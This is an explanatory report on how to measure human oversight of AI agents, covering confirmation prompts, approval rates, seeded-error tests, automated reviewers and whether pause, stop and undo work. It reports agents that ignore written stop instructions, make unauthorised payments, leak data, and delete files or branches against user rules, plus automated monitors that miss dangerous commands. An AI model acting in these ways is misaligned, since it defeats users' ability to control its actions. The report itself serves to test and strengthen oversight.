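In the office, software around the model holds every payment until someone answers a confirmation request. OpenAI's browser agents have instead relied on training the model to stop and ask for confirmation, which it sometimes fails to do. OpenAI therefore tests how often the model asks when it should and calls the result recall, which is confirmation coverage measured on a set of test tasks.

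For Operator, OpenAI sorted actions by the harm they could do to the user or others and by how easy they were to reverse. Purchases, emails and deletions of calendar events required safeguards such as explicit confirmation, and the agent was not allowed to trade stocks. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, average recall for confirmations was 92%. On some sites, such as email services, the agent also paused whenever the user left the page, a form of supervision that would not appear in a count of prompts.

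Before adding confirmations and other safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 typical requests and found 13 errors. Someone could easily have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI says the confirmations cut the risk by about 90%, but doesn't explain in the card how it calculated that figure. Asking the user to confirm a misdated reminder also helps only if the user notices the date.

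OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports confirmation recall of 91.0% for the product that absorbed Operator in July of that year, against 90.8% and 92.1% for two versions of Operator. OpenAI called the 91.0% an underestimate because the test had wrongly counted many cases as failures. For critical actions, the results were 100.0% for financial transactions and changes to permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. Neither 2025 card gives the precision of the confirmations, which matters because a model that asked before every click would have perfect recall.

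In 2026, with GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI replaced the single confirmation policy built into the model with its own rules for high-risk actions and further rules that developers can write for their products. Users could not set their own rules at launch. OpenAI also introduced a new version of the test, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable. Adjustable rules also make scores harder to interpret. If a developer's policy omits deletions, a model that never asks about them follows the policy perfectly, but its coverage of consequential actions may be poor.

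OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives scores for seven models. The scores range from 0.98 to 1.00 for both financial transactions and high-stakes communication, and from 0.91 to 0.94 for confirmations in general. They are so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish one model from another.

A harder test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) separated them. OpenAI placed models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, sales and other applications. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI counted unintended outcomes rather than scoring confirmations, first without a confirmation policy and then with one.

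| Rate of unintended outcomes | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, without policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All kinds, with policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without policy | 33.5% | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with policy | 5.3% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks, without policy | 15.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 4.3% |
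| Data leaks, with policy | 8.5% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions in July, but in the September tasks it made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 7.4%, even with the policy. The two results are compatible because the September tasks were deliberately confusing. Together they suggest that a high score on the confirmation test is weak evidence of how a model behaves in less clear situations, where users most need to be asked.

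The policy prevented more than half of Sol's unintended outcomes but only about an eighth of Astra's, since Astra caused far fewer without it. Counting unintended outcomes is an improvement in one respect, because the purpose of asking the user is to prevent them. But the rates don't measure how often each model interrupted the user, so an agent that asked 50 questions per task could have the same rate as one that asked a single well-placed question.

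OpenAI came closer to testing for both kinds of error when it evaluated Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands and blocks those it judges unsafe. The September card describes a test of this reviewer for "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents. OpenAI wrote 30 forbidden actions for each of six kinds of risk, such as destructive actions and unapproved spending, and measured how many the reviewer rejected. It also replayed 5,000 unaltered requests from its employees' agents to see how often the reviewer refused ordinary work. A confirmation test could use the same design, with one set of tasks to find missing prompts and another to find needless ones.

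Replacing user prompts with automatic review by a second model also lowers both the confirmation share and coverage, because the user is no longer asked before those commands run. This happens even if the model catches more mistakes than the user did. The log needs a separate field for automatic checks, because a person and a model may fail on different cases.

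## Testing whether approval is a real check

In the invented log, users approved 388 of 400 requests, an approval rate of 97%. This may mean that nearly all the requests were harmless or that users were not reading them. When harmful requests are rare, the rate barely changes with how carefully users read. If two of the 400 requests were harmful and users approved all the others, the rate would be 99.5% if they caught both harmful requests and 100% if they caught neither.

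Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company thinks most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve them without reviewing. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users are evidently willing to refuse the agent, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and they may reject one just to ask for changes. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%. Better-behaved models or less careful users could explain the rise.

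Some users may read an approval prompt and still be unable to judge it. In 31 of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs the script, whatever it contains.

The approval rate also leaves out actions covered by standing rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. As users exempt routine commands, riskier ones make up more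 of the remaining prompts, so the approval rate should fall. The people still answering prompts may also be more careful, as impatient users switch them off. A change in the approval rate could come from either of these shifts.

### Planting known errors

A seeded-error test measures attention more directly. The tester chooses the errors, disables their effects, places them early and late in sessions, records each decision and its time, and debriefs the participants. The result is the catch rate, which is the number of seeded errors that users refuse or report divided by the number they see.

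The errors should resemble mistakes the assistant could make, and a careful user must be able to spot them. In the office, one error could be an invoice from a known supplier with an unfamiliar account number, provided the approval prompt shows both the new number and the one on file. If the prompt shows only the amount, the test measures the quality of the prompt rather than the employee's attention.

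Some errors can be much harder to catch than others. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. On some tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%), but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The pilot had not revealed this difference. A tester should therefore use several errors and report a catch rate for each. An employee who refused every payment would have a perfect catch rate, so the session also needs harmless requests that look unusual.

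There are two ways to make a test error harmless. One is to change only the text of the approval prompt, as Anthropic did, so that people who approve what looks like a dangerous command are approving a harmless one. The other is to have the software show the user a false request and block it whatever the user decides. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the nonprofit MLCommons, proposes doing this periodically with bank staff who approve agents' actions. Either method needs a trial on a dummy account first. If the software blocks a payment, it should return a simulated receipt, or the user may notice that the money never left and guess that it was a test.

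The tester should randomly assign people to meet an error either among the first ten prompts or after fifty. Otherwise the late group may contain mostly people who click quickly. Ideally, each person sees only one error, because finding it makes them more alert. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after one with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that discovering an error makes people more careful for a short time, but the result is tentative because the group with the intervening task had only six people.

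Besides the decision and its time, which the event log already holds, the tester should record any details the user opened. A short interview can then identify lucky refusals, such as a false invoice that someone refused because he was leaving for lunch. More detailed records can show where checking breaks down. Dissanayake and colleagues traced the 43 silent defects that programmers failed to fix:

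| What happened | Defects |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the mandatory one | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A specific check, but for a different risk | 5 |
| A check that exposed the defect, which the programmer did not recognise | 5 |
| The programmer recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Few of these programmers had skipped checking. Most had looked in the wrong place, which a log of clicks would not reveal.

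In the debriefing, the tester explains which request was false and that it had no effect, asks whether the person suspected a test, and offers to delete the data. If colleagues are likely to discuss the test, the debriefing may have to wait until everyone has finished. Debriefing also makes a repeat test harder to interpret. After the programmers saw their results from the first half of the study, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Some of that rise may be due to practice, and a firm that tests the same staff every month is partly measuring how well they remember the last test.

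### Deception and being observed

The test works only if users do not know which request is false, so researchers have to conceal something. They can limit the concealment by withholding the study's purpose without lying about it. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an experiment in which people supervised an agent on manipulative web pages, also withheld its focus from participants so that they would behave naturally. People can still consent in advance to a study in which some of what they see may be false.

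Consent is harder to get at work because employees cannot easily refuse their employer. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people. A firm could announce that it runs such tests, publish only group results, and keep individual results from managers. Without such protections, staff have good reason to reject anything slightly odd, which would raise the catch rate but make the assistant useless.

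Being observed probably makes people more careful, but an artificial task can make them less careful because mistakes have no consequences for them. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant reported putting in less effort because the tasks felt low stakes, while another suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. A laboratory catch rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary work. Hsu and colleagues list this as an open question.

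### The Claude Code experiment

Anthropic reported the largest test so far on 7 August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring, would produce this kind of drop. But it may not explain all of it, because the announcement doesn't say whether the vendor placed the commands at random.

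Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands, much as in OpenAI's Auto-review. This automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
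| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, just six more than the check alone, so human approval added little protection, at least in this experiment.

A high catch rate means little if the check also blocks a lot of harmless work, and the August announcement gives no false-alarm rate. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the employee wanted. The company said then that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

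Anthropic published the August figures to defend a product change. From 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode by default, instead of asking users to approve each action. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so none of their own projects were at risk. It is unclear how many of them could read a dangerous command. They are "professional testers" in the announcement but "paid developers" in its chart, as described by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Willison, a programmer, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands.

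Data from real sessions avoid the experiment's artificial setting. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model also graded the harm. The figures agree with the experiment but are much weaker evidence that manual approval caused the higher rate of harm.

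### People who refused more often

An experiment from the same week produced a very different result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and messages. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

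Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to participants for approval. In the third, participants set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Review by a model | User-written rules |
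|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved, out of those that produced a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Excessive actions carried out, out of all attempted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

Writing rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but gave weaker protection. After statistical adjustment, the share of excessive actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among rule-writers than among participants who reviewed each action individually (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 themselves, and only 15 ran automatically under the rules.

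The approval rate of 66.8% partly reflects which actions produced a prompt. "Never" rules had already blocked 31 excessive actions, many of which the rule-writers would presumably have refused if asked. But the rule-writers still have the worst result in the last row of the table, which counts those 31 as blocked. Yan could not establish why the rule-writers approved so much. They reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem. They were not reliably faster either, once the time spent writing rules is included.

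### Why the two studies disagree

In Yan's study, the group asked to approve each action refused 59.7% of the excessive ones, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Bad requests made up 7 of the 18 in Yan's study, but each of Anthropic's sessions contained only one, and some sessions ran past 50 prompts. Rarity is known to affect how people detect targets. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data missed fewer targets, and raised more false alarms, as targets became more common.

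A rough calculation suggests that the rarity of bad requests is unlikely to fully explain why Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of them. Signal detection theory treats people's ability to tell good requests from bad ones separately from their readiness to refuse. Yan's participants refused 59.7% of excessive actions and 5.9% of necessary ones. Suppose Anthropic's testers had the same ability but, because bad requests were rare, refused only 3% of harmless prompts, the refusal rate for all prompts in Claude Code. The standard form of the theory, which assumes normal distributions with equal variance, then predicts that they would catch about 47% of bad requests. A catch rate of 13.6% would mean they refused only about one harmless prompt in 500. That is possible, since Anthropic does not report how many they refused.

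Habituation does not fully explain the gap, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The difference in tasks probably matters more. Yan's participants only had to make decisions about plain sentences such as "Read your private messages", while Anthropic's testers had to judge shell commands in the middle of other work.

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, so how to interpret the low catch rate in Anthropic's test depends on who the testers were. If they were developers, their expertise should have helped them. If many couldn't read a shell command, the low rate may be due more to the prompt than to inattention.

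The studies also define a bad request differently. Yan counted an action as excessive if the task did not call for it, even if the user might welcome it. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is not much of a lapse in attention. Without that item, they approved 32% of the excessive actions instead of 40%. Excluding it widens the gap between the studies, because Yan's participants already refused more of the bad requests, even though theirs were milder. An experiment could measure how much the rarity of bad requests contributes to the gap by showing the same prompts to the same kind of people, with one bad request in some sessions and seven in others.

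### Approval time, edits and refusals

Seeded tests take effort, so firms will often rely on signals already in their logs. Hsu and colleagues suggest looking at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They would classify an agent as more autonomous than its settings imply if approvals look reflexive. They don't set thresholds, which they say need field testing.

Approval time is better evidence that a user did not read a prompt than that they did. At 240 words a minute, a 40-word prompt takes ten seconds to read, so a user who answers in one second has not read it all. A user who answers after a minute may have been doing something else. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.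 Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built attention checks into a tool that suggests code to students. Higher acceptance rates were correlated with worse results on the checks, and longer pauses over suggestions with better results, but the students who paused may have been better programmers.

An edit is stronger evidence than an approval that the user looked, since a user has to see a recipient's name to correct it. But many approval prompts offer only "yes" and "no", and a user who softens the tone of an email may never check the address. The refusal rate is ambiguous in the same way as the approval rate, because it falls both when the agent improves and when users stop reading.

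Asking users directly produces a more flattering picture. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who work in software and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. They could choose more than one answer:

| What they said about permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| I check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
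| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim requests | 33.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |

A catch rate of 13.6% would be surprising if three-quarters of users really checked dangerous requests more carefully, although the two groups may not be comparable. One explanation is that users have to notice that a request is dangerous before they can check it more carefully. People also judge their own checking poorly. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect unfixed.

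One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure instead of preference. Software that learns from past clicks which actions to allow could therefore give permanent permission for actions that users approved only because they were tired or rushed.

### How many errors are enough

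Suppose the office firm plants one error with each of 40 employees, and six of them catch it. The catch rate is 6 / 40, or 15%, but a sample this small leaves a wide margin of error. The Wilson interval suits small samples and low rates. With catch rate p, sample size n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here that gives (0.198 ± 0.121) / 1.096, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. The simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 4% to 26%. It fails if nobody catches the error, because for 0 out of 40 it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 9%. For the 143 out of 1,053 in Anthropic's experiment, the Wilson interval is 11.6% to 15.8%.

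Comparing early and late errors requires even more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, a tester needs about 106 people in each group. Showing five errors to each of the firm's 40 employees would produce 200 decisions, but it would not make up for the shortage of people, because one careless employee might miss all five errors and one who spots the first will probably watch for the rest. If everyone caught either all five errors or none, the 200 decisions would contain no more information than 40. Testers should therefore report both the number of participants and the number of errors shown, and group decisions by person when calculating the interval.

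## Checking that pause, stop and undo exist and work

Users who approve a harmful request can still limit the damage if they can stop the agent in time or reverse what it has done. An audit shows which of these controls a product offers. To find out whether they work, the tester has to interrupt and undo real actions on dummy accounts, then check the files, mailboxes and balances directly, because the interface may show that a stop or undo succeeded when it failed.

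### Auditing the controls

The audit checks the same things for pause, stop and undo: whether the control exists, whether the user can see it while the agent is acting and reach it from the keyboard, and whether it covers every kind of action. Keyboard access matters because some people cannot use a mouse. American and European accessibility laws already require interfaces that people with visual or motor impairments can operate (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*).

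Here is a completed audit sheet for a later version of the office assistant, which now has an undo command:

| Kind of action | Stop button visible while it runs | Stop works by keyboard | Pause offered | Undo offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete a file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send messages | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, through a recall request |
| Pay an invoice | No, the bank's page covers it | Yes | No | Yes, through a cancellation request |

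This assistant has pause, stop and undo, but the user cannot pause a mailing or see the stop button during a payment. The last column shows only whether the software offers an undo command, not how much the command can reverse. For example, a recall request achieves little if the customer has already read the message.

Staufer and colleagues also recorded stop controls in their index of 30 agents (cut-off 31 December 2025). Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, even though they run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only choice was to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. Few firms would do either to stop a single bad email. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to step in once a task had started.

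The index also covers approval and monitoring. Three developer tools required explicit confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands, while four browser agents asked for confirmation only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Five agents had a mode in which the user watches critical actions live. Ten showed a detailed trace of their actions, and six showed a summary of their reasoning. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit.

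These counts describe what is documented, so a stop button listed in the index may not work. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The counts are also almost a year old, and Claude Code, which the index covers, has since changed its default approval mode. The AI Agent Index website presents the 2025 edition, and the newer evidence on stopping and undoing comes from experiments and bug reports, which can't be used to update a figure such as 20 out of 30.

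Feng and colleagues identified six design patterns in the interfaces of 22 publicly available agents. One of these, control transfer, includes interruption and takeover. Interruption pauses or stops the agent, while takeover lets the user work directly in the agent's environment, for example by typing into the browser it was using. An audit should record takeover separately, because a user who can only stop the agent may be left with a half-completed form. Feng and colleagues want regulators to protect such controls, since developers might otherwise remove them for convenience or under market pressure. They also want evaluators to verify that the controls behave as expected.

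### Controls that cover less than they seem to

A control can pass the audit and still have limits that users cannot see. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 incidents from public bug reports about coding agents (14 involving Claude Code, 12 OpenAI's Codex and 4 Google's Gemini CLI). In three, a control failed even though the user had understood it correctly. One user had written rules that prohibited Gemini CLI from deleting Git branches (separate lines of work on a project) and running other dangerous commands. The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent deleted a branch twice.

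In 17 incidents, the control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in project subfolders. The agent loaded these rules only when it opened a file with one tool, but it was editing files with shell commands instead. A corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed. An audit would have recorded the rules as present. To find this kind of gap, a tester has to try each control against every way the agent can reach the same result, such as deleting a file with the file tool, with a shell command and from inside a script.

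In five of the remaining ten incidents, the user had relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it. In the other five, the user had not known that the agent or tool could do such a thing.

None of these counts is a failure rate. Yan used a purposive sample, choosing reports that showed what the user expected, what the agent did and how a boundary, a stop or a recovery went wrong. People rarely file a bug report about a rule that worked, so the sample lacks the successes needed to calculate a rate. Three out of 30 therefore doesn't mean that a tenth of controls are broken, or even that broken controls cause a tenth of failures, because Yan favoured well-documented cases. A script ranked 1,161 reports and marked 608 as promising, and Yan read the 90 highest-ranked of these, plus 16 from an earlier search. The last batch of 30 still contained five new families of technical fault,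 so the list of ways to fail is incomplete. One person did all the coding. The incidents are most useful as a source of test cases.

### Testing stop

Stop latency is the time between the user's stop command and the system's halt. Evaluators should also count the actions the agent takes during that time, because an agent can do a lot in a few seconds. The system has halted when nothing the agent started is still running and nothing new begins, which may be after the screen shows "Stopped".

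Suppose the office assistant is emailing an outdated price list to 40 customers, and the employee presses stop at 10:15:02. The screen shows "Stopped" one second later, but the mail program keeps sending queued messages until 10:15:09, and 14 more go out after the employee presses stop. If each message counts as an action, the stop latency is 7 seconds and 14 actions. If the whole mailing counts as one action, the latency is 7 seconds and zero actions, even though 14 more customers have the wrong prices.

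The latency also depends on what the agent is doing when the command arrives. A tester should press stop while the model is writing, while a tool is running, while a confirmation prompt is open, and while a second agent is working for the first. Replacing the model with a script that replays prepared answers makes the stop arrive at the same point each time. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) uses such scripts to test the harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls. It turns 30 design decisions into testable conditions. The core condition for stopping is that no new tool call or request to the model begins after the stop command. Joshi's own harness had passed a test of that condition but failed the full checklist item on stopping, which includes other requirements.

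For each operation running when the stop command arrives, the tester should record separately whether it finished, had no effect or left something half done. The software may abort these operations, let them finish or reverse them, and Feng and colleagues treat the choice as an open design question. Aborting immediately gives the shortest latency, but it could leave a payment made and not entered in the accounts, which is unlikely to count as the "safe state" that Article 14 of the AI Act requires.

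Results must include the runs in which the agent did not stop when told to. If a tester tries to stop an agent 20 times, and 17 runs halt within two seconds while 3 continue to the end of the task, the median latency is under two seconds with or without those 3. A report should therefore give the longest latency and the number of runs that did not stop, as well as the median.

### Asking an agent to stop

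A stop button acts on the software around the model, which can refuse to run the next call, but a model may read a typed "stop" and carry on. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, obey a written instruction to stop. Each had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs. After the first or second command, a notice told the agent to halt and issue no further commands. The notice appeared in the output of the agent's most recent command in half of the runs, and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

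None of the 40 runs stopped. The agents issued about 2.5 more commands on average after the notice, essentially finishing the check. They never mentioned the notice when it appeared in the command output. When it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs, but tended to finish the work first. Because an acknowledgement doesn't show that an agent has stopped, the tester has to count the commands issued after the notice.

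Munirathinam then repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared asking the agent to stop with forcing it to stop on a simpler simulated task. To force a stop, a program checked for the halt notice and ended the agent's loop as soon as the notice appeared.

| Test | Models | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Server check, notice in command output | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 |
| Server check, notice in conversation | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 |
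| Server check repeated, notice in command output | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 |
| Server check repeated, notice in command output | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 of 20 |
| Simulated task, agent asked to stop | Six models | 28 of 120 |
| Simulated task, software enforces the stop | Six models | 120 of 120 |

The samples are small. Zero stops in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, and the 95% interval for Gemini's 16 stops in 20 runs is 56% to 94%. Gemini completed the check in all ten runs without a notice, so its early stops were a response to the notice. On the simulated task, the 23% average combines very different rates, since Gemini stopped voluntarily in all 20 of its runs and each of the other five models did so in at most 5 of 20. The 120 enforced stops check the engineering, since the program could hardly do anything but stop once the notice appeared.

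Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date, but the method is still useful. A tester should press the button in some runs and type "stop" in others, each time in the middle of a task. When a notice at login barred agents from a server, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs, so a test at the start of a task would have made it look fully obedient.

An agent that obeys a stop command can still cause problems afterwards. In one of Yan's incidents, a Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a Git command to revert the files without checking for unsaved work. A Codex user stopped a step that had stalled, and the next message started it again. In another Codex incident, the screen showed an error for a change that had gone through, which led to a retry that duplicated the work.

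Users' interventions contained the problem fully in 6 of the 30 incidents, partly in 8 and not at all in 8. In the other 8, the user did not intervene or the report did not show the result. Yan proposes that interfaces distinguish completed actions from cancelled ones after a stop, and mark retried changes so that a second attempt cannot duplicate the first. A tester can record what the screen shows after each stop and compare it with the files and accounts.

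### Testing pause

After a pause, the agent is supposed to continue working, often with a changed instruction. Pause works if the agent completes the revised task without repeating finished work or acting on the old instruction.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) presents the closest published test, InterruptBench, built from 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a map and a forum. The agent starts with a request that is incomplete, mistaken or too specific. About 60% of the way through, measured by the number of actions in an earlier run, the user adds, corrects or withdraws a detail. A program then checks the final result against the user's full intention.

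When the user added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of the 165 tasks (55%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 73 (44%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 63 (38%). Three models with downloadable weights completed between 22% and 30%. Most successes came within about ten actions of the new message.

A tester has to check the form the agent is filling in as well as the agent's reply. In one failure, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. An agent may acknowledge such a change but leave the old address in the "From" field, and then report times for the wrong route. Similarly, an office assistant might agree to pay only half of an invoice now but leave the full €1,840 in the bank's form.

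InterruptBench does not measure how much the interruption itself lowers an agent's success rate. Opus completed 22 tasks when it never received the missing detail and 91 when it did, which shows that it used the new information. But the comparison runs had only the incomplete request, and a fair comparison would give the agent the full instruction from the start. The same problem affects the tests with several interruptions. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with none to 42% with three because each message supplied another part of the task, not because users interrupted more often. If the office assistant completed 80 of 100 tasks with full instructions from the start, and 68 when the last detail arrived during a pause, interrupting it would have lowered its success rate by 12 percentage points.

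Zou and colleagues also inserted their messages between two actions, so the agents never had to wait. A real pause can last an hour, long enough for a login to expire or a colleague to edit the same file. Testers should therefore change something during the pause, such as paying by hand an invoice the agent was about to pay, and see whether the agent checks before paying it again.

### What undo can restore

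The restore rate is the share of undo attempts that return everything the action changed to its earlier state. Files, conversation state and outside effects need separate rates, because restoring each takes a different mechanism and some outside effects cannot be undone.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent undoing the action must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An email that has reached a customer fails the last requirement. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls such actions compensable, meaning that they cannot be reversed exactly but a follow-up can leave things in an acceptable state. The sender of a wrong email can send a correction, and the buyer of a ticket can cancel it for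 a fee. A test report should count compensation separately from restoration and state what it required, such as a fee or extra work.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility. They put 333 in the least severe class, which includes read-only tools. Of the other 203, they labelled only 31 as exactly restorable and put 115 in the most severe class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These labels are drafts, and when one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help, 75 of the new ratings matched the original labels. Firms should therefore test whether undo works in their own tools instead of copying a label from a list.

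#### Files

Undoing a change to a file can destroy someone else's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a text file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. When the software restored its saved copy, the original text came back exactly, but the second writer's change was lost. A method that merges the versions kept the later change when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they overlapped. In a database, removing a table the agent had created could also erase a row someone had since added to it.

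Both undos would count as successes under the definition of restore rate, since everything the agent changed returned to its earlier state. A good test therefore includes a change by somebody else between the action and the undo, and records separately whether that change survived. Waghmare and Sufi used a few artificial files and databases, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often.

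#### Conversation state

Conversation state is the record of the session that the model works from. If undo restores a deleted price list but the record still shows it as deleted, the assistant may keep drafting replies as if the list were gone.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that saves the conversation and the working files together at each of the model's decisions. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it can restore both to an earlier point, with a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. Zhuang and colleagues also continued each of 50 failed runs in two ways. Four succeeded when the agent carried on from the failed state, and 15 succeeded when it was allowed to rewind.

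The most useful result for anyone testing undo comes from switching off parts of the system:

| What the rewind restored | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Conversation and files | 87.8% |
| Files only | 65.9% |
| Conversation only | 43.9% |
| No rewind | 62.2% |

Restoring only the conversation was worse than having no rewind, probably because the agent resumed from an earlier point in the conversation while the files still contained its later changes. A product that lets users return to an earlier message without restoring the files could have the same problem. Testers should check both the conversation and the files after every undo.

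How far back the undo goes also matters. In one task, the agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files it had been told to preserve. Restarting from the beginning restored the files but lost repairs the agent had already completed. Returning to the point just before the mistake kept the repairs.

The agent in these experiments decided for itself when to rewind, helped by a program that reported the first unmet requirement after each submission. The results therefore measure how often tasks succeed and provide little evidence about users who press undo. Zhuang and colleagues also state that their system restores only the working files. It cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services.

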